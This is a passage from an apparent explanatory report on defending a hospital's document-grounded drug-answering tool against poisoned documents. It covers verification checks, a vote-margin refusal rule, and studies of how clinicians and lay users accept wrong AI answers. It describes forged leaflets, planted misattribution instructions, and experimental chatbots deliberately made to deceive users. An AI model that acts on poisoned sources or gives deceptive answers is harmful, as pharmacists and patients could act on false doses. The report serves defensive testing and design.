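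Exact quotation catches invented sources, altered doses, and planted instructions to attribute a claim to a guideline that doesn't contain it. It does not catch the forged leaflet, because the false sentence is in the leaflet. A genuine quotation can also mislead if the model leaves out an exception in the next sentence. Quotation also can't prove that something is absent, so a claim that a contract has no service levels needs the clause-by-clause check.

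#### Refusal when sources conflict

A cautious tool could refuse to answer whenever two passages disagree, but a single forged passage would then be enough to block every answer on a subject. A better rule uses the size of the lead. Let a be the number of votes for the leading answer and b the number for the second, this time including any poisoned votes. The tool answers only if

a − b > m

where m is now the largest number of poisoned passages that the builder wants to withstand. If a false answer leads by more than m, it would still lead after the removal of m poisoned votes, so the clean passages must already favour it. The poisoned passages can't win the vote for it by themselves.

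With this rule, the tool would answer in the 7–1 and 6–2 cases above. It would refuse in the two ties and in the 1–2 case, where the ordinary vote gave the false answer. It would also refuse in the 5–4 case, which the ordinary vote got right. For an answer to be guaranteed when m passages are poisoned, the clean passages need a lead of more than 2m.

The rule works worst for questions about rare drugs. When only one passage is relevant, the lead can never exceed 1, so the tool will always refuse. The pharmacist then has to look elsewhere, perhaps for the questions where help would be most useful. Removing superseded guidelines from the search would at least prevent refusals unrelated to any attack.

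#### Checks against trusted sources

The third check compares the finished answer with a source that the forger can't edit. Software extracts the claim, such as a drug's starting dose, and looks it up in a separate reference, perhaps the national regulator's register. A bank can compare a figure from an uploaded annual report with the company's official filing. The reference has to be independent of the document, because an intruder could change both a supplier's leaflet and the same supplier's drug database.

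Of the three checks, only this one can expose a forged leaflet when it is the sole document on its subject. But if the reference covers a question reliably, the hospital could answer from it directly, without the larger library. The check is most useful for answers that combine a few facts from the reference with local guidance that no outside source contains.

Where no reference exists, the tool can run the same question through the model without any documents and flag any disagreement between the two answers. In the tests by Amirshahi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered most general-health questions correctly without documents, so this comparison would have exposed many of the errors that misleading pages caused. It would also flag changes in medical advice that came after the model's training, and it would miss any false claim that the model also makes without documents. Someone at the hospital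 would have to decide which answer was right in each flagged case.

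## Measuring whether readers catch a wrong answer

If a forged leaflet gets past every check on the documents and the answer, the pharmacist who reads the answer is the last person who can stop the error. An approver can't learn from attack success rates how often pharmacists catch such errors, because most attack tests end with the model's output. To measure this, testers have to show wrong answers to real readers and record what the readers do.

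### Recording two answers from each reader

A survey about trust doesn't measure whether readers catch a wrong answer, though it is inexpensive to run. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A pharmacist may distrust the tool but follow it anyway, or trust it in general but reject a particular answer.

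The reader's final answer isn't enough either. If a pharmacist and the tool both end up with the right answer, the tool may have corrected the pharmacist or merely agreed. If both end up wrong, the tool may have misled a pharmacist who knew better, or the pharmacist may have been wrong from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore recommend recording the reader's own answer first:

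1. The reader answers the question without the tool.
2. The reader sees the tool's answer.
3. The reader gives a final answer, which can be the same as the first.

The test must include some wrong answers from the tool, and the testers need to know which ones are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the reader's first answer matches the tool's, because nobody can tell whether the reader then relied on the tool or on their own judgement. When the two answers differ and one is right, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the reader or the tool was right and whether the reader kept their first answer or switched to the tool's.

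| Reader's first answer | Tool's answer | Reader's final answer | Outcome | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The tool's | Correct reliance on the AI | a |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Under-reliance | b |
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance | c |
| Right | Wrong | The tool's | Overreliance | d |

Two rates summarise these outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often readers switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often readers kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

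RAIR = a / (a + b)

RSR = c / (c + d)

Ideally, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 100%. A reader who accepts every answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and a reader who ignores the tool has the reverse.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists these rates alongside two simpler ones. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Both count a switch to a right answer the same as a switch to a wrong one, so neither shows whether readers catch errors.

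RSR counts overreliance only when a reader gives up a right answer for a wrong one, so it misses a pharmacist who knows nothing about a rare drug and accepts a false dose from a forged leaflet. Testers should let readers choose "I don't know" as their first answer and also report the share of all wrong answers that readers accepted.

Asking readers for their own answer before showing them the tool's may change what they do. Someone who has just committed to an answer might defend it more firmly than a pharmacist who asks the tool because they have no answer yet. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for people's own answers first. Testers can check for the effect by showing a random half of the readers the tool's answer from the start, then comparing how many errors the two halves make.

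### CORA and the 46 physicians

The most relevant study of cited answers is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system that answers dermatology questions, and tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries. In this test, CORA searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, and the openly available model Llama-4 Scout chose the answers.

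Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages. They judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The researchers asked participants not to consult anything else.

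Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected a wrong answer in 110 decisions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 23. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong.

The RAIR and RSR results are more mixed than the averages, especially when split by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. A hospital that looked only at the averages would probably approve the tool.

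| Situation and desired response | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept their answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The overall RSR comes from adding the two groups:

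(8 + 23) / (23 + 25) = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Physicians almost always kept their own right answer when no passage seemed to support a wrong one, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a passage did. The overall figure of 64.6% is therefore a poor summary of either situation.

The RSR calculation includes only 17 of the 23 lost right answers, and the paper doesn't explain the other six. If the 48 cases are complete, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer in those six, and the physician changed it anyway.

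#### What accuracy alone would reward

The physicians' first answers were right in 521 of the 736 decisions. If they had always followed CORA, they would have been right in 644, made up of 473 of those 521 and 171 of the 215 they first got wrong.

| Physicians' habit | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep their own answer | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| What they actually did | 64.3% | 64.6% | 82.6% |
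| Always accept CORA's answer | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Switch only when CORA is right | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

The physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had accepted every answer. A hospital that trained its staff to maximise average accuracy could therefore teach them to stop checking, and they would then accept every forged leaflet that reached them. This danger has little effect on average accuracy while wrong answers are rare.

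Other measures that combine right and wrong advice have the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

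#### Why a supporting citation was persuasive

The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting passage and 65.8% when they did not. In the 144 cases where a physician saw support and only one of the two was right, it was CORA in 121, so switching to CORA's answer was usually the better choice.

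It was a good bet because nobody had tampered with the guidelines or the textbook. Chanda and colleagues argue that no passage could have supported CORA's wrong answers, and that some only looked convincing because they covered the right disease or drug. A forged leaflet would actually support the wrong answer, so 8 of 23 is probably a better guide to its effect than 23 of 25, though still a rough one.

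In 2023, Greshake and colleagues speculated that citations might make people trust a chatbot too much. According to Chanda and colleagues, later research found that even randomly chosen citations increased the trust lay readers reported. CORA's results add evidence about physicians' actual decisions.

#### How far the CORA figures can be trusted

The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. They may also have been less sure of themselves on questions where a wrong answer seemed well supported. The figures therefore show that perceived support and switching were correlated, but not how much of the switching the citations caused.

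The counts are also small. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 8 of 23 and 79% to 100% for the 23 of 25. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

CORA's errors were ordinary mistakes rather than the result of attacks, and they tended to occur on hard questions. Physicians' initial answers were right in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (52%), compared with 473 of the 644 where it was right (73%). An attacker can choose a subject that readers know little about.

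The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook and highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage, and both choices may also have affected the results. In a hospital, readers might find a forged guideline more convincing if it carried a familiar name, or become suspicious if they didn't recognize the publisher.

The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain, because no group of physicians reconsidered their answers without CORA. Reconsidering alone may account for some of the 110 corrections.

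### Wrong advice given to doctors on purpose

Only 48 of the 736 decisions could count towards RSR, because CORA was usually right. Other researchers have made the advice wrong on purpose, which gives them more errors to study and lets them control where the errors occur.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional diagnostic resources. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

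Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the adjusted drop on them was about 28 points.

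Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence than CORA that wrong advice causes wrong decisions. But every participant had taken the course, so, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial shows that training did not prevent the harm, but not whether it reduced it. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a similar trial with 72 physicians, found that warning cues beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

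An earlier experiment found a much larger effect with simulated AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

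| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages are not RSR, because the radiologists did not first rate the images on their own. The radiology news site Diagnostic Imaging also notes that the study did not compare reading with AI to reading without it. Some radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 images without any suggestion. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that nothing was at stake for the readers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

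### A compromised chatbot and a deceiving assistant

Two studies gave wrong advice to people without specialist knowledge. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 Windows users set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced the model with one they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a three-letter password or running several antivirus programs at once. The participants had no internet access to check the advice.

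Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. The paper also states that participants used the bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 affected tasks. These counts are inconsistent, because the eight who followed all of it, at two tasks each, would account for all 16 tasks and leave none for the other four. The two counts may be based on different definitions of following the advice.

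Participants' reports of trust were a poor guide to their actions. The researchers classed 17 of 28 reports on the bad advice as distrust, yet 12 of the 15 participants followed at least some of it. One person carried out the firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness", because they had no experience of configuring a firewall. Others trusted the chatbot more because it correctly told them where to find a Windows setting, though this didn't show that they should change it. A pharmacist might similarly gain confidence in a wrong answer because it came with a working link and a correct page number.

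*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that is closer to document-grounded answering. In it, 917 people recruited online in the US and UK answered factual questions about short news and history videos. Some had only the videos, and others also had an AI assistant that could process them. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

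In that third round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video answered about 20% of questions correctly. With no assistant, people who had skipped the relevant part of a longer video got about half right. The false answers lowered accuracy much less among people who had watched the relevant part. They scored below people without an assistant by 9.4 percentage points for short videos and 5.1 points for longer ones.

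In the deceived group, people had skipped the relevant part of the video for 45% of answers about short videos and 60% of answers about longer ones. The share who asked the assistant and then checked the video rose when the assistant began to deceive them, but only from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for longer ones. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 with or without the assistant, so asking readers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

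People chose whether to watch the video, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Still, the most likely reason watching helped is that the video contained the right answer. The result therefore supports opening citations to catch a misstated guideline, but not a forged one.

### Experts and lay readers

The results don't allow a direct ranking of experts and lay readers. The inexperienced radiologists and the people who skipped the videos were both right about 20% of the time, but the radiologists were grading mammograms while the others were recalling details of a robbery at the Louvre. A fair comparison would give people with different experience the same task.

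Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged over half of those images. In the CORA study, accuracy improved at every level of experience, but that doesn't show whether senior physicians were better at rejecting wrong answers.

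Lit and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge of the subject matters more than general ability. Most participants distrusted the advice to disable the screen lock because they understood what could happen to an unlocked laptop. More of them trusted the advice to install several antivirus programs, which sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the programs can interfere with one another. A pharmacist who would spot a false claim about warfarin may do little better than a lay reader at spotting one about a new cancer drug.

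In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, so a hospital should be careful with published results on reliance. It also shouldn't expect staff to be more sceptical of an answer just because it is labelled as AI-generated. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

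### Testing readers with a poisoned document

None of these experiments traced a real poisoned document from the search step, through a model's answer, to a reader's decision. They differed in how the advice became wrong and what readers could check it against.

| Study | Why the advice was wrong | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA made mistakes with genuine documents | The cited passages |
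| Qazi and colleagues | Researchers inserted errors into recommendations | Conventional diagnostic resources |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers chose wrong suggestions | The mammogram |
| Lit and colleagues | Researchers trained the model to give bad advice | Nothing outside the chatbot and the laptop |
| Møller and colleagues | Researchers instructed the model to give false answers | The video |

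In all five studies, any evidence readers could check was genuine. A forged leaflet changes the evidence as well as the answer, so a hospital can't just multiply a published attack success rate by a reader error rate from one of these studies. It can instead run a small experiment using answers its tool produced from a poisoned copy of the corpus.

Chanda and colleagues recommend varying answer correctness and citation quality separately. Four kinds of test item would cover the main cases for a hospital.

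| Test item | Tool's answer | Cited page | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Right | Genuine, and supports the answer | There is no problem to find |
| Misquoted source | Wrong | Genuine, but doesn't contain the claim | The reader's knowledge, or opening the citation |
| Forged source | Wrong | Forged, and contains the claim | The reader's knowledge, or an independent source |
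| Missing warning | True but incomplete | Genuine | The reader's knowledge, or a fuller source |

For each question, the testers should randomly assign each pharmacist to see either the misquoted version or the forged one. The false claim should be identical in both, so that any difference in RSR comes from the citation. The software should record whether each pharmacist opened the citation and whether they consulted anything else. If pharmacists who open the citation do better with a misquoted source but worse with a forged one, the hospital will know that opening citations is not enough protection.

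Incomplete answers need separate items because readers can fail in two ways. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that measured omission in ten breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An answer that leaves out the early blood test, as in the earlier warfarin example, could lead to the same kind of error. To measure whether pharmacists notice the omission, testers should ask them what they would do for the patient, not only whether the answer is correct.

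The test needs enough wrong answers to produce a useful RSR. Suppose 30 pharmacists each answer 20 questions, four of them with a wrong answer from the tool. That gives 120 wrong answers. If the pharmacists' own first answers are right in 70% of those cases, 84 count towards RSR. At an RSR of 65%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same pharmacist tend to be alike. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, as it might be in normal use, just 21 of the 600 answers would count towards RSR.

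Adding more errors makes the estimate more precise but the test less realistic. Pharmacists who notice several errors in a row may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which would make the measured RSR too high. Dratsch, Lit, Møller and their colleagues all started with a run of right answers, which better imitates a tool that its users have come to trust.

Finally, the testers should tell participants afterwards which answers were false and give the correct ones. Lit and colleagues ended their sessions by presenting the correct security advice. A hospital has a stronger reason to do the same, since a pharmacist might otherwise remember a false dose from the test and use it for a patient.

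## Designing answers and reviews so that errors are noticed

If a test shows that pharmacists accept too many wrong answers, the hospital can change what the screen shows them and what they must do before acting on an answer. A good change makes pharmacists reject more wrong answers without making them reject right ones, and adds so little time that they don't look for ways around it.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

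Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was right half the time. Theta gave either the answer alone or the answer with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
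|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so pharmacists answering questions about drugs would probably agree with fewer wrong answers.

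Links without an explanation did best against wrong answers, but they don't always give the best average accuracy. If Theta were right in a share p of cases, people's accuracy in per cent would be

Links only: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

Explanation and links: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

Accuracy is the same with and without the explanation when the tool is right about 57% of the time. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, adding the explanation would raise accuracy from 71% to 77%, even though readers would accept more of the wrong answers. A hospital might therefore keep explanations for routine questions and shorten them where a single wrong answer could injure someone.

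Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, and something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to let a model blend a guideline and a forged leaflet into one paragraph, which would hide their disagreement from the reader.

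Explanations looked more useful in an experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short descriptions. Those who also saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI.

However, the step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have exposed errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a plain diagnosis. With a ranked list of five diagnoses, they followed the wrong top choice in 80.0% of such cases. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes another experiment with 457 clinicians, in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based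 explanations gave no significant protection.

### When a link prompts a check and when it ends one

Two other experiments seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, because links made people trust answers more whether or not the links justified that trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links to relevant web pages, and others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

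*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans, using answers from Google's AI search summaries. Links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were valid.

Both studies measured trust but not whether people accepted wrong answers. Kim and colleagues measured both. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but fewer people agreed with the answer. A link can make an answer look better supported and still help readers reject it if they open the page and find that it contradicts the answer.

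In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Ding and colleagues found that people checked citations in only 9.8% of cited answers, even when hovering the mouse over a citation counted as a check. After people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that, because clicks were so rare, the benefit Kim and colleagues found may have come more from the linked sites' credibility than from their content. That may be part of it, but when Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% for those who had none. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still got 63% of these questions wrong, although the linked pages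 were genuine and mostly accurate.

| What the reader does with the link | Likely effect on a wrong answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't open it | The answer looks better supported | Trust ratings from Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues |
| Opens a genuine page that contradicts the answer | More readers reject the answer | Kim and colleagues, though readers chose whether to click |
| Reads a genuine passage that seems to support the answer | Many readers give up their own right answer | CORA, though readers judged the support themselves |
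| Opens a forged page that contains the claim | The reader becomes surer of the error | None of these studies tested this |

### Highlighting doubtful figures

A screen can also direct readers to the part of an answer that most needs checking. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this with 120 people who used an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars. For the last pair, the tool's first response often contained a wrong measurement.

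Without highlighting, 26% of people chose the right car. This rose to 53% when the tool highlighted in red the figures that the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and to 58% when it also highlighted the other figures in green. Accuracy on the easier pairs stayed high in all three groups. People with highlighting took longer, since most of them ran at least one more search, while most people without it decided after the first.

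The set-up favoured highlighting, because the model assigned low probability to the figures it got wrong, and the researchers had supplied it with the correct measurements for any follow-up search. A model that copies a false dose from a forged leaflet will probably give that dose a high probability, because the number is in its prompt. The dose would then be highlighted in green instead of red, which would reassure the pharmacist. A hospital could instead highlight figures on which its sources disagree and leave out the green.

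Highlighting may also make readers doubt correct answers. Li and Aral found that it lowered trust, whether it marked only low-confidence text or high-confidence text as well. People also spent less time evaluating highlighted answers. Highlighting only the disputed words should limit this effect, but neither study tested that.

### Friendly answers and the choice to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied whether people check a chatbot's answers when a web search is one click away. Their 199 participants answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. For some participants, the chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

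The friendly style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, although the margin of error runs from almost no increase to nearly fourfold. The estimate for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so friendliness may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. A hospital's tool can leave out the praise and emojis used in the friendly style.

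Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to visit them when the chatbot was wrong. If a hospital leaves checking to its pharmacists' judgement, some will probably check nearly every answer and others almost none.

Visiting websites didn't predict better answers either. Yazan and colleagues think people stopped once they found one page that agreed with the chatbot. Such pages were easy to find because the researchers had used the most common misleading answer from the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Of these experiments, this one is the most like a poisoned library, since a reader who looked further could find the same falsehood again. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but a second tool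 that searches the same library could retrieve the same forged leaflet.

People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, including when it was right. A general warning not to trust the tool could lead pharmacists to reject correct answers too.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make readers think before they can accept an answer, such as giving their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong suggestions after considering why the AI might be mistaken. However, the most effective steps were often the ones people found most frustrating. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites evidence that such steps can worsen automation bias and tire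 physicians with alerts.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 physicians use an AI in one of two orders. One group saw the AI's analysis of each written case from the start. The other first answered using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

| Measure | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
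| Score before seeing the AI's analysis | Not measured | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Average time, leaving out six physicians who didn't follow the procedure | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |

The difference in final scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved these decisions in 36% of cases and worsened them in 8%.

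The trial therefore gives no reason to expect higher average scores from answering first. It also doesn't show which order helps people catch more wrong advice, because the researchers didn't plant errors and the AI alone scored close to 90%. But answering first does record the initial answers that a hospital needs to calculate relative self-reliance (RSR).

Having readers work alone before they use the model works better when they have enough time. In an essay-writing experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who worked alone first and had enough time wrote essays that were less one-sided, without making fewer arguments. When time was short, people who got the model late made fewer arguments than those who had it early (2.58 versus 3.72). A pharmacist with a patient waiting may be similarly short of time.

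### Required checks for high-risk questions

The hospital could require a check, whether or not the pharmacist doubts the answer, for every question about a dose, an interaction or a drug in pregnancy, and whenever an answer rests on a single source or its sources disagree. Confidence isn't a good trigger for a check, since the model's and the reader's can both be high when the answer is wrong.

Checking only the riskiest answers saves time. Suppose pharmacists ask 200 questions a day and each check takes 90 seconds. Checking every answer would take five hours a day, while checking the 20 riskiest would take half an hour.

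The check should also be easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that making verification more worthwhile reduces overreliance. The software could open a trusted drug reference at the right entry and ask the pharmacist to select what the reference recommends. A box confirming the check would be quicker, but the pharmacist could tick it without looking.

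### A second reviewer

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI gave the second opinion, but it wasn't fully independent. In a sample of cases where the AI received the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answers didn't fully prevent this. A hospital that asks pharmacists to answer first should therefore save their answers without sending them to the model.

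None of these experiments tested a second human reader, so the argument for adding one is theoretical. If two pharmacists each miss 40% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16%. If they read the same forged leaflet, they may miss the same errors, and the figure could be close to 40%. The second pharmacist should therefore work from a different source, without seeing the tool's answer or the first pharmacist's decision. *From model failure to system harm* adds that a clinician who is present also needs the knowledge, time and authority to intervene.

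### When the cited page is forged

Many participants in Kim and colleagues' study wrote that they rejected Theta's answer when a linked page contradicted it, because they trusted the page more. This helped them because the pages were genuine. A forged leaflet would match the answer drawn from it, so the reader needs information that the forger didn't write.

The screen should name whoever supplied the file, using the hospital's own provenance records, because a forger can put any publisher's name and logo on a document.

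The date a file entered the library is more useful than the date printed on the file. A leaflet that was added two days ago and contradicts two older documents could be a forgery or a genuine update, so the pharmacist should confirm it with the issuer.

Only comparing a claim with an independent source can show that it is false, because a forged file from a compromised supplier can have a correct origin and a plausible date.

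### A screen for one drug question

Suppose the pharmacist asks again whether a patient starting fluconazole needs a different warfarin dose. The search returns two genuine documents and a forged leaflet. The invented screen below starts with the disagreement instead of trying to settle it in a fluent paragraph: "Sources disagree on whether these drugs interact. Check the regulator's entry before deciding." The sources are listed under that message.

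| Source | What it states | Supplied by | Added to library | Compared with regulator's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital guideline on antifungals | Fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect | Guideline committee | 14 months ago | Agrees |
| Fluconazole leaflet | Fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect | Drug database | 2 years ago | Agrees |
| Warfarin leaflet, new edition | **The two drugs do not interact** | Drug database | 2 days ago | **Disagrees** |

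Some parts of the full screen have experimental support, but others are inference.

| Part of the screen | What the pharmacist does or sees | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | Chooses "change the plan", "no change" or "don't know" before seeing the sources | Everett and colleagues tested the order, but not its effect on catching planted errors |
| Notice of disagreement | Reads that the sources conflict | Inference from the contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment |
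| Highlighting | Sees only the disputed claim marked | Spatharioti and colleagues tested highlighting based on the model's confidence, not on disagreement |
| Links | Can open each document | Kim and colleagues tested links to genuine pages |
| Origin and date | Sees who supplied each file and when | Inference |
| Regulator's entry | Reads the section on interactions and records what it recommends | Inference, though other forcing steps have reduced overreliance |
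| Second review | Sends the question to a colleague if the conflict remains | Inference |

For a rarely used drug, the forged leaflet might be the only source, so no disagreement between sources would appear. The screen should then show that the answer rests on one recent document and that no independent source has confirmed it. If the regulator has no entry either, the pharmacist has to contact the manufacturer or a drug information service.

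The hospital can compare this screen with its current one using the misquoted and forged test items described earlier. It should record how many wrong answers pharmacists catch, how many right ones they reject, and how long they take. It should also test the screen without the regulator's entry. If pharmacists then accept the forged leaflet about as often as on the current screen, the other parts add little protection against forgery, and the hospital could drop the slowest of them.

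## Estimating the remaining risk and meeting legal duties

Even with screening, voting and better screen design, some poisoned documents and careless decisions will get through. Someone at the hospital has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may later have to show a regulator or court how they decided. They can use a rough calculation to choose which protections to improve first, but not to predict how many patients an attack would harm.

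### A chain of three probabilities

Let R be the event that the search retrieves a poisoned document, H that the model then gives a severely harmful answer, and A that the reader accepts it. For one question, the chance of all three is

P(R) × P(H | R) × P(A | R and H)

where the vertical bar means "given". Published tests offer values for the second and third factors, but not for the first in a hospital library, so the retrieval rate of 1 in 1,000 questions used here is an assumption. The second factor is 7.8%, the Clinical Harm Event Rate (CHER) of Qwen-2.5-72B under indirect attack in MPIB. The third comes from the CORA study, in which physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, and in 2 of 25 when none did.

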